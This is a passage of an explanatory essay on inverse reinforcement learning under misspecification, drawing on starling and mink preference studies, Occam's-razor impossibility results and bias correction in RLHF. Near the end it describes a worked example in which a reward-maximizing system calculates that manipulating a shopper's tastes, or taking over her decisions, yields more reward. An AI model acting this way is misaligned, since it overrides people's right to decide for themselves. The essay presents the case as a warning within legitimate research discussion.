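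*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance that depends on how reward functions rank different ways of behaving. To calculate it, we remove from each reward function everything that can't affect the ranking, scale what remains to a length of 1, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions give the same ranking, and 1 means opposite rankings. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

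| True advantage of A | Inferred advantage of A | Squared error | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 81 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With this distance, Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They prove that if choices change smoothly with rewards, as they do under softmax, even a tiny change in behavior can produce a distance close to 1. In the two-option case, this happens when a bird that should choose A 51% of the time chooses it 49%. The ranking distance counts this as the worst possible error because it ignores the size of the difference between the options, but a keeper loses little by confusing two options that are almost equally good.

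Besides disagreeing about distances, Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and don't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds.

The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which errors the softmax model tolerates when data are unlimited. Its results assume that the real chooser takes every action at least occasionally. A softmax learner is then guaranteed to infer rewards that imply the same best behavior as the true rewards if and only if the real chooser takes the best action most often in every situation. The full ranking of behaviors is guaranteed to match only if the real chooser also follows softmax, although its β may differ from the assumed one. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choice has no such guarantee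 for any kind of error.

The full ranking can be wrong even when the learner identifies the best option. Suppose an animal takes its favorite option 50% of the time, its second choice 30% and its third 20%, however much each is worth, and the true values are 10, 9 and 0. With β at 1, a softmax learner infers values of 0.92, 0.41 and 0. It correctly identifies the best option, but it ranks an even mix of the first and third options, with an inferred average value of 0.46, above the second option. The mix is actually worth 5 on average, and the second option is worth 9.

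When choices form a sequence, the learner also needs the right discount factor, γ. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee nearly correct rewards, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. However small the error in γ, some reward functions lead to a ranking distance of about 0.5 or more. The same is true of small errors about what follows each action.

Suppose a bird can fly straight to a feeder or stop at a perch on the way. We can add 90 to the reward for flying to the perch and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. If the discount factor γ is 0.90, these changes cancel out, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. A learner that assumes this γ can't distinguish the original rewards from the changed ones. But if the bird's true γ is 0.89, the changes make stopping at the perch worth 1 more, which may be enough to make it the better route.

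This example depends on rewards about a hundred times larger than their net effect. We could rule out such rewards if we knew that flying to or from a perch is neither rewarding nor costly in itself. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of these failures, but only if the true reward function satisfies the restriction.

### Learning the bias from data

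One remedy is to learn the behavioral model along with the rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming*, trained a neural network to reproduce how a chooser plans, including any biases. This could infer rewards more accurately than assuming a wrong model. But the network planned less accurately than an exact method, which hurt the inferred rewards far more than the added flexibility helped.

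According to Hong and colleagues, the approach uses behavior from several similar tasks and works poorly without some prior knowledge of the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching the chooser in more environments doesn't remove the need for assumptions.

In more recent methods, such as those of Banerjee and colleagues (2025) and Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), researchers specify the type of bias, for example inattention or limited foresight, and learn its details from data. This makes sense given Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming the right type of bias helps even when its assumed strength is wrong.

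### Keeping every reward function that fits

Another remedy is to keep all the reward functions that are compatible with imperfect behavior. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this without assuming any particular pattern of errors. Instead, the user declares a limit, ε, on how far each chooser falls short of the best possible behavior. The method keeps a reward function only if every chooser satisfies

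best possible total reward − chooser's total reward ≤ ε

Adding a chooser can shrink this set but can't enlarge it. Riccardo Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that imperfect choosers narrow the set, but their method also needed an optimal chooser.

For the bird that chooses A 80% of the time, suppose the values of A and B are never negative and add up to 1. If ε is 0.1, A's value can be anything from 0.44 to 0.75. This range includes equal values, which are compatible with any behavior, and some values that favor B. Data from more birds could narrow the range, but it could never exclude equal values, and it could not exclude a very slight advantage for B unless we assumed that one of the birds was optimal.

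Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues select the single reward function that gives the observed choosers the largest advantage over a worse baseline, such as random choice. For our bird, this gives A a value of 0.75. If we had set ε at 0.05, the value would have been 0.625. We can therefore conclude that A is better only by assuming that the bird does better than chance, and the size of the difference depends on the declared limit.

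The method is most useful when different choosers make different mistakes. In one simulation, choosers crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one of them. The inferred rewards were scored by how far the truly best behavior fell short of optimal under them, where 0 is ideal. As the number of choosers grew from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which tends to give high rewards to common actions even when they are mistakes, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

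They also trained a small language model on examples from five simulated demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

Adding choosers helps much less if they all share the same bias. The starlings that preferred early information gave up 0.3 meals per choice. If we set the limit ε below this, the method would reject a reward function that rewards only food. If we set it higher, the method would accept that function and many others, including some that reward information. To choose the right limit, we would already need to know how much the birds were losing in terms of what they value. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking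 how well the results perform, but acknowledge that a more principled method is needed.

### Which mistakes matter most for animals

These results come from proofs, simulations and human players, so applying them to animals is an inference. Of the four kinds of mistake, getting the noise wrong is usually the least harmful. As long as an animal takes the better option more often, a wrong β changes the size of the inferred difference in value but doesn't reverse it. So rats that explore more when they are uncertain may seem to care less about the reward than they do, but we should still be able to tell which action they value more.

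Leaving out a hidden state can reverse the inferred order of the rewards, as pooling hungry and sated choices did for the sated animal. A wrong model of how the animal values or chooses options can also reverse it, but mainly when the options are close in value. For the starlings that learned about four keys, being the better key in its setting was worth about 3 seconds of waiting. A learner that ignored this would probably still rank a 5-second key above a 20-second one, but it might rank a 12-second key that was the better one in its setting above a 10-second key that was the worse one in its own. Context can have a much larger effect in roundworms, where adding one odor reversed a two-to-one preference between two others.

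Mistakes about an animal's beliefs, or about how it counts time, can cause the largest errors in the inferred rewards. Such mistakes led a naive learner to infer that starlings were averse to food when the birds had preferred early information.

A mistake about beliefs can also go unnoticed until the environment changes. A learner that ignored the value of time would correctly predict our forager's even split between A and B while the background rate stayed at 0.667. If the rate fell to 0.333, the learner would still predict an even split, but the forager would choose A 88% of the time. A hidden state such as hunger can cause the same problem if we infer values only from hungry animals and then use them to choose food for sated ones.

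Even with a correct behavioral model, a learner can infer the wrong rewards. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that no standard model guarantees rewards that still lead to the best behavior when the discount factor or the outcomes of actions change. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys boring work will predict her behavior correctly 99% of the time, and its mistake may become obvious only when it offers her boring work that doesn't help her reach a goal.

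## What an adaptive explanation adds, and which value to recover

A learner that thinks a woman enjoys boring work, when she is working toward a distant goal, will eventually make a wrong prediction. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some mistaken explanations fit everything a chooser does in every situation, so no amount of observation can show that they are wrong.

### Any reward fits any behavior

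Armstrong and Mindermann divide a chooser into a reward function R and a planner p, which is their name for the behavioral model. The chooser's policy, π, is what it does in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so a shortage of data isn't the problem. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy for every reward function.

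This leaves anyone who wants to help the chooser with very little information. Suppose a keeper must supply either A or B, and one of them is worth 1 to the animal and the other −1. The wrong choice means a loss of 2 compared with the right one. Flipping a coin gives an average loss of 1, whichever option is better, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

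When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Their main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

To see why, suppose a simplified starling always chooses Info over Noninfo, and always chooses a color that is always followed by food over one that never is. At least five explanations fit these choices.

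| Explanation | What the starling values | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Food | Takes the option with the most food per second, ignoring hopeless waits |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Takes Info and the food color, whatever its rewards |
| Greedy | The act of taking Info or the food color | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | Anything except taking Info or the food color | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward |
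| Reasonable, reversed | Going without food | Takes the option that is worst by its own values, ignoring hopeless waits |

Any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations consist of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "ignore the rewards" or "take the largest number", so they are among the simplest explanations. The reversed explanation is the reasonable one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple but has the opposite rewards.

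Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation of a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment they cite, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify the size of this bias for each product and person.

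### How far the result goes

The length of a program depends on the computer language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single symbol 0 and all the others are very long. Their results apply to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number, take little code. This is a limitation, but we would have to know the right explanation already to design a language around it.

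A more serious weakness is that they don't prove that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture, and support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple way to derive values from behavior. These facts suggest that the reasonable explanation is complex, but human behavior is complex too. If brains work by pursuing goals, the shortest program for the behavior might contain the reasonable explanation. The degenerate explanations would then have to include that program and be slightly longer.

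Even then, the reversed explanation would be only slightly longer than the reasonable one. Under the standard version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so five extra bits would make the reversed explanation 32 times less likely. A learner that picked the shortest program would get the right answer. But a 3% chance of doing the opposite of what somebody wants is still worrying, and watching for longer wouldn't change the odds, because both explanations predict the same behavior.

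Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't help, because the degenerate explanations can run almost as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

Evidence about the chooser's internal workings is more promising. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls rather than folds. She may want Bob's money and have inferred from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She would call either way, but if we could read the algorithm in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior. We would still need to know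 what each part of the algorithm represented. Researchers have come close to this for odor preferences in roundworms, but not for human values.

All five explanations predict the starling's choices equally well, so none of this matters for prediction. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences rather than to predict their choices. To satisfy them, a learner needs what he and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because we often agree about what other people want.

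### What evolution can supply

Adaptive explanations look like a good source of these assumptions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest starting from resource rationality, which attributes many apparent errors to sensible use of limited time and computing power. For example, acting from habit takes less time and computation than planning. A learner built to assume such errors would give little weight to planners that ignore or reverse rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail as an assumption.

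Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea in which behavior that seems irrational is rational for our ancestors' environments. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, though the two are "certainly" not the same.

An animal's goals differ from fitness for good reasons. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, point out that an animal can't use fitness to make decisions, because the effects on fitness take longer than its lifetime to appear. It needs signals that arrive soon enough to learn from. As *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* explains, genes make a sweet taste rewarding, and the animal learns how to get it.

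According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), Singh and colleagues found in 2009 that the reward functions that led simulated learners to the highest fitness could differ from the fitness function itself. So even a perfectly adapted animal might not value what evolution selects for.

The best reply to the objection is that we can use evolution to model how an animal chooses without assuming anything about what it values. We can test this with the starlings. Suppose we think a starling is equally likely to like food or be averse to it, and that it either ignores hopeless waits when counting time or counts every second. If the bird always chooses Info, then either it likes food and ignores hopeless waits, or it is averse to food and counts every second.

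If we have no reason to favor either rule, the probability that the bird likes food stays at 50%. But suppose we conclude from the argument about abandoned chases that the bird is 80% likely to ignore hopeless waits. The probability that it likes food then rises to 80%, although we assumed nothing about its tastes. The reply therefore partly works, but more choices between Info and Noninfo would leave the figure at 80%, so our conclusion depends on the evolutionary argument. Seeing the bird repeatedly choose the color that signals food would raise the probability to almost 100%, because a bird averse to food should avoid that color.

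But this works only because we left out the reversed explanation. Evolution can't exclude it, because a bird that disliked food and always took the option it liked least would eat as much as an ordinary bird, and would survive and reproduce just as well. We reject this explanation because we assume that animals tend to choose what they value, an assumption that doesn't come from evolutionary theory.

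The evolutionary argument also requires some knowledge of goals, though not the chooser's own. Vasconcelos and colleagues could work out that ignoring hopeless waits was harmless only by assuming that food was good for the starlings' ancestors. Nobody would dispute that, but it is much harder to say what our ancestors gained from music or privacy, and therefore which errors in pursuing them natural selection would not have removed. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong describes human preferences as a series of evolutionary "kludges" rather than a single natural thing, and expects assumptions that work in one setting to fail in another.

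Where the ancestral problem is well understood, we can also use evolution to predict when a bias should appear. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports simulations in which selection produced choosers that misjudge probabilities, with errors like those of people who have to learn the odds by trial and error in changing conditions. Many experiments that ask people to choose between gambles find instead that people give too much weight to probabilities below about 35% and too little to higher ones. A learner could therefore expect different errors depending on how a person found out the odds. Because a plausible evolutionary story is easier to invent than to test, the learner would still need to check that expectation against data.

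### Four kinds of value

Even with the right behavioral model, a learner has to decide which kind of value to recover. Economists define utility as whatever a person's choices maximize, and *Evolutionarily stable preferences* notes that they treat it as a mathematical tool, not as a description of what goes on in the person's head. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that behavioral ecologists work in the opposite direction. They start with assumptions about the environment, the available actions and how each action affects fitness, then predict that the animal will take the best action. If it doesn't, they revise one or more of those assumptions. They don't suppose that the animal has fitness as a goal.

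An optimal foraging model can therefore correctly explain why a behavior evolved without identifying what the animal wants. The starlings that preferred food they had learned about while hungry show how much the different kinds of value can differ.

Suppose two keys each give 6 units of food, the slow key after 15 seconds and the quick key after 10. A bird learned about the slow key when it had 10 units in reserve and about the quick key when it had 100. If benefit is the square root of reserves, as before, the bird stored a value of 0.84 for the food from the slow key and 0.30 for the food from the quick one. Suppose also that each second of waiting subtracts 0.04 from a key's value. The bird now has 100 units again.

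| Kind of value | What it measures | Result for this bird |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to fitness | Effect on survival and reproduction | Quick key better by 0.20, because the food is the same and comes 5 seconds sooner |
| Stored value | What the bird learned about each key | Slow key better by 0.34 |
| Value expressed in one state | What the bird chooses now | Slow key in 58% of choices (at β = 1), but perhaps neither if it can rest |
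| Welfare | The bird's health and how it feels | Unknown from its choices |

Stored and expressed value agree when only the two keys are available, but they can differ when the bird has another option. After a large meal it may prefer to rest, then peck eagerly the next morning, although it has learned nothing new about either key.

Welfare could differ from all the others. The longer wait might frustrate the bird or make no difference to it. If the slow key's food were gradually making it ill, its choices might not change until it connected the illness with the food. Fitness is an especially poor guide to welfare in captivity. Grafen (2002) notes in *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour* that farmers often control reproduction or prevent it altogether. Food then contributes little or nothing to an animal's reproduction, but the animal still needs to eat.

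Which value to recover depends on the purpose. A biologist testing a foraging model needs to know about fitness, while someone predicting the bird's choices needs to know its stored values and current state. A keeper who wants the bird to live well needs to know about its welfare, and choices are only one source of evidence for that.

### Preference tests and animal welfare

Researchers who study farm and laboratory animals face this problem because they often use the animals' choices to decide what housing to provide. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes an experiment by Marian Dawkins in which hens normally preferred a cage with litter on the floor and no food to one with a wire floor and food. Hens that had gone without food chose the cage with the wire floor and food. A farmer who tested only hungry hens could conclude that litter hardly matters to them.

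One way to measure how much an animal wants something is to make it work for it. Cooper and Mason varied the weight of the doors that mink had to push open to reach several activities, and treated the weight as a price. Grafen objects that mink differ from shoppers in two ways. A mink that has opened a door can stay as long as it likes, whereas a shopper pays for each item. The total weight that a mink will push in a day also isn't fixed, as a shopper's budget is.

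Suppose a mink swims for an hour a day, in six visits of 10 minutes. When the door gets heavier, it makes two visits of 30 minutes. Somebody counting visits would conclude that demand had fallen by two-thirds, but the mink still swims for an hour a day.

Grafen's own model has the animal choose a repeating sequence of activities and how long to spend on each. For every activity,

benefit rate = (benefits from all bouts + benefits from all gaps between bouts) / total time

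The benefit from a gap can be negative, as when an animal gets hungrier between meals. The animal chooses the sequence that maximizes a utility function of all the benefit rates. Grafen leaves this function unspecified, so that an experiment could show that play matters a great deal to an animal even if nobody knows why play evolved.

In Grafen's simulations, heavier doors led to longer bouts, as in the mink example. When food and water were easy to get, the simulated mink had time to spare and fed inefficiently, but it still maximized its utility. An observer who assumed that animals always try to feed quickly would have mistaken this inefficiency for an error.

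Grafen's model leaves out the animal's state, which he acknowledges is its main limitation. He left it out partly because hunger is easy to define but a need for play isn't, and he didn't want to favor the needs scientists understand. The omission matters because no single ranking of the two cages would describe both the hungry and the fed hens that Dawkins studied.

Repeating the test can show whether a preference is stable. Maia and Volpato (2016), in *A history-based method to estimate animal preference*, combined individual fish's color choices from a series of tests, weighting older and more recent choices differently. But even a strong, stable preference may not be a good guide to welfare. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that animals don't always choose what is best for their health, and that preferring an item doesn't mean they suffer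 without it. To find out whether they suffer, researchers have to remove the item and look for signs of distress or poor health.

### Systems trained on human choices

Developers who train AI systems on people's choices also need to decide which value they want to infer. When a user picks one chatbot answer over another, the choice expresses what the user values in one state, and the developer may treat it as a sign of what is good for the user.

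Biases make it harder to infer rewards from choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for one class of fixed biases, a biased user in one environment can act exactly like an unbiased user in another, so the system can't tell them apart however long it observes them. But if the bias depends on what the user believes, as confirmation bias does, the system can identify it by intervening with a series of trials that give no reward. This is the same strategy as changing an animal's background rate to find out what it expects.

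*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes the simpler correction of lowering β for comparisons where a bias is likely. Those comparisons then influence a score less when better comparisons also help determine it. But lowering β can't reverse a bias. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and no other comparisons involve either answer. A softmax learner scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher with β at 1 and 2.03 higher with β at 0.2, because a lower β requires a larger difference in value to explain the same majority.

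Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always have a complete ranking to recover. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom may neither prefer one nor consider them equal. If she answers differently on different days, averaging her answers won't uncover a hidden preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people affected negotiate standards suited to an AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the system follow them.

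### Whether to correct apparent biases

The case for correction is that people often choose what they later wish they hadn't. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving a person's preferences should not always obey her if she is irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see value in asking how we would act if we were more thoughtful and better informed. They would give more weight to choices people made after longer deliberation.

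*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* applies this to tastes that suited our ancestors but harm us now, such as a love of sugar and fat. It observes that societies usually leave people alone when little is at stake, and use warnings and social pressure when the danger is greater. It suggests that AI systems first look for an easy fix, such as better weight-loss drugs, and if there is none, discuss with people what they would want if they knew more.

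Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that anyone aligning AI with human preferences must address the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that discredit them. If we favor our own group only because this helped our ancestors compete, for instance, we may have no good reason to want an AI system to do the same. But a value isn't mistaken just because it evolved, since natural selection presumably also shaped our concern for our children.

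In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong warns that programmers who "correct" an error in a system that learns values are often adding their own preferences. He also argues that no simple definition can separate biases from preferences without relying on human judgment.

*Normative assumptions* gives the example of a buyer who offers more for a product in one situation than in another. If the only difference is a random number she has just heard, almost everyone would call this a bias. If the seller complimented her in one situation and insulted her in the other, it is less clear whether this is a bias. If the seller did this in front of a worldwide audience, paying less after the insult seems perfectly reasonable. The change in her offer could be the same in all three cases, so our judgment must depend on what we think people care about.

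A commenter on the same post makes this point about money pumps, in which someone with cyclical preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up with the item she started with. She might simply enjoy trading, though economists treat her behavior as proof of irrationality.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a system that maximizes its estimate of somebody's rewards may gain by changing what she wants. Suppose it can serve a shopper's present tastes for a total reward of 10, or manipulate her into wanting something that is easy to supply. It is 99% sure that her original tastes would still be the real ones after the manipulation, in which case manipulating her would yield a reward of 9.95. If the new tastes are the real ones, it would yield 100. The expected reward from manipulating her is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.85, and the calculation gives no weight to her right to decide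 for herself, so the system manipulates her. If she is irrational to begin with, it has even more to gain by taking over her decisions.

People can tell us when they regret a decision, and Armstrong thinks this kind of regret helps us see ourselves as partly irrational. Starlings can't tell us, so a keeper who removed the Info key would have to judge from their health and behavior whether they were better off. The birds would get two and a half times as much food. If they chose Info only because they ignore waits they know will bring no food, removing the key would correct a mistake, but if they value knowing early whether food is coming, it would take away something they want.
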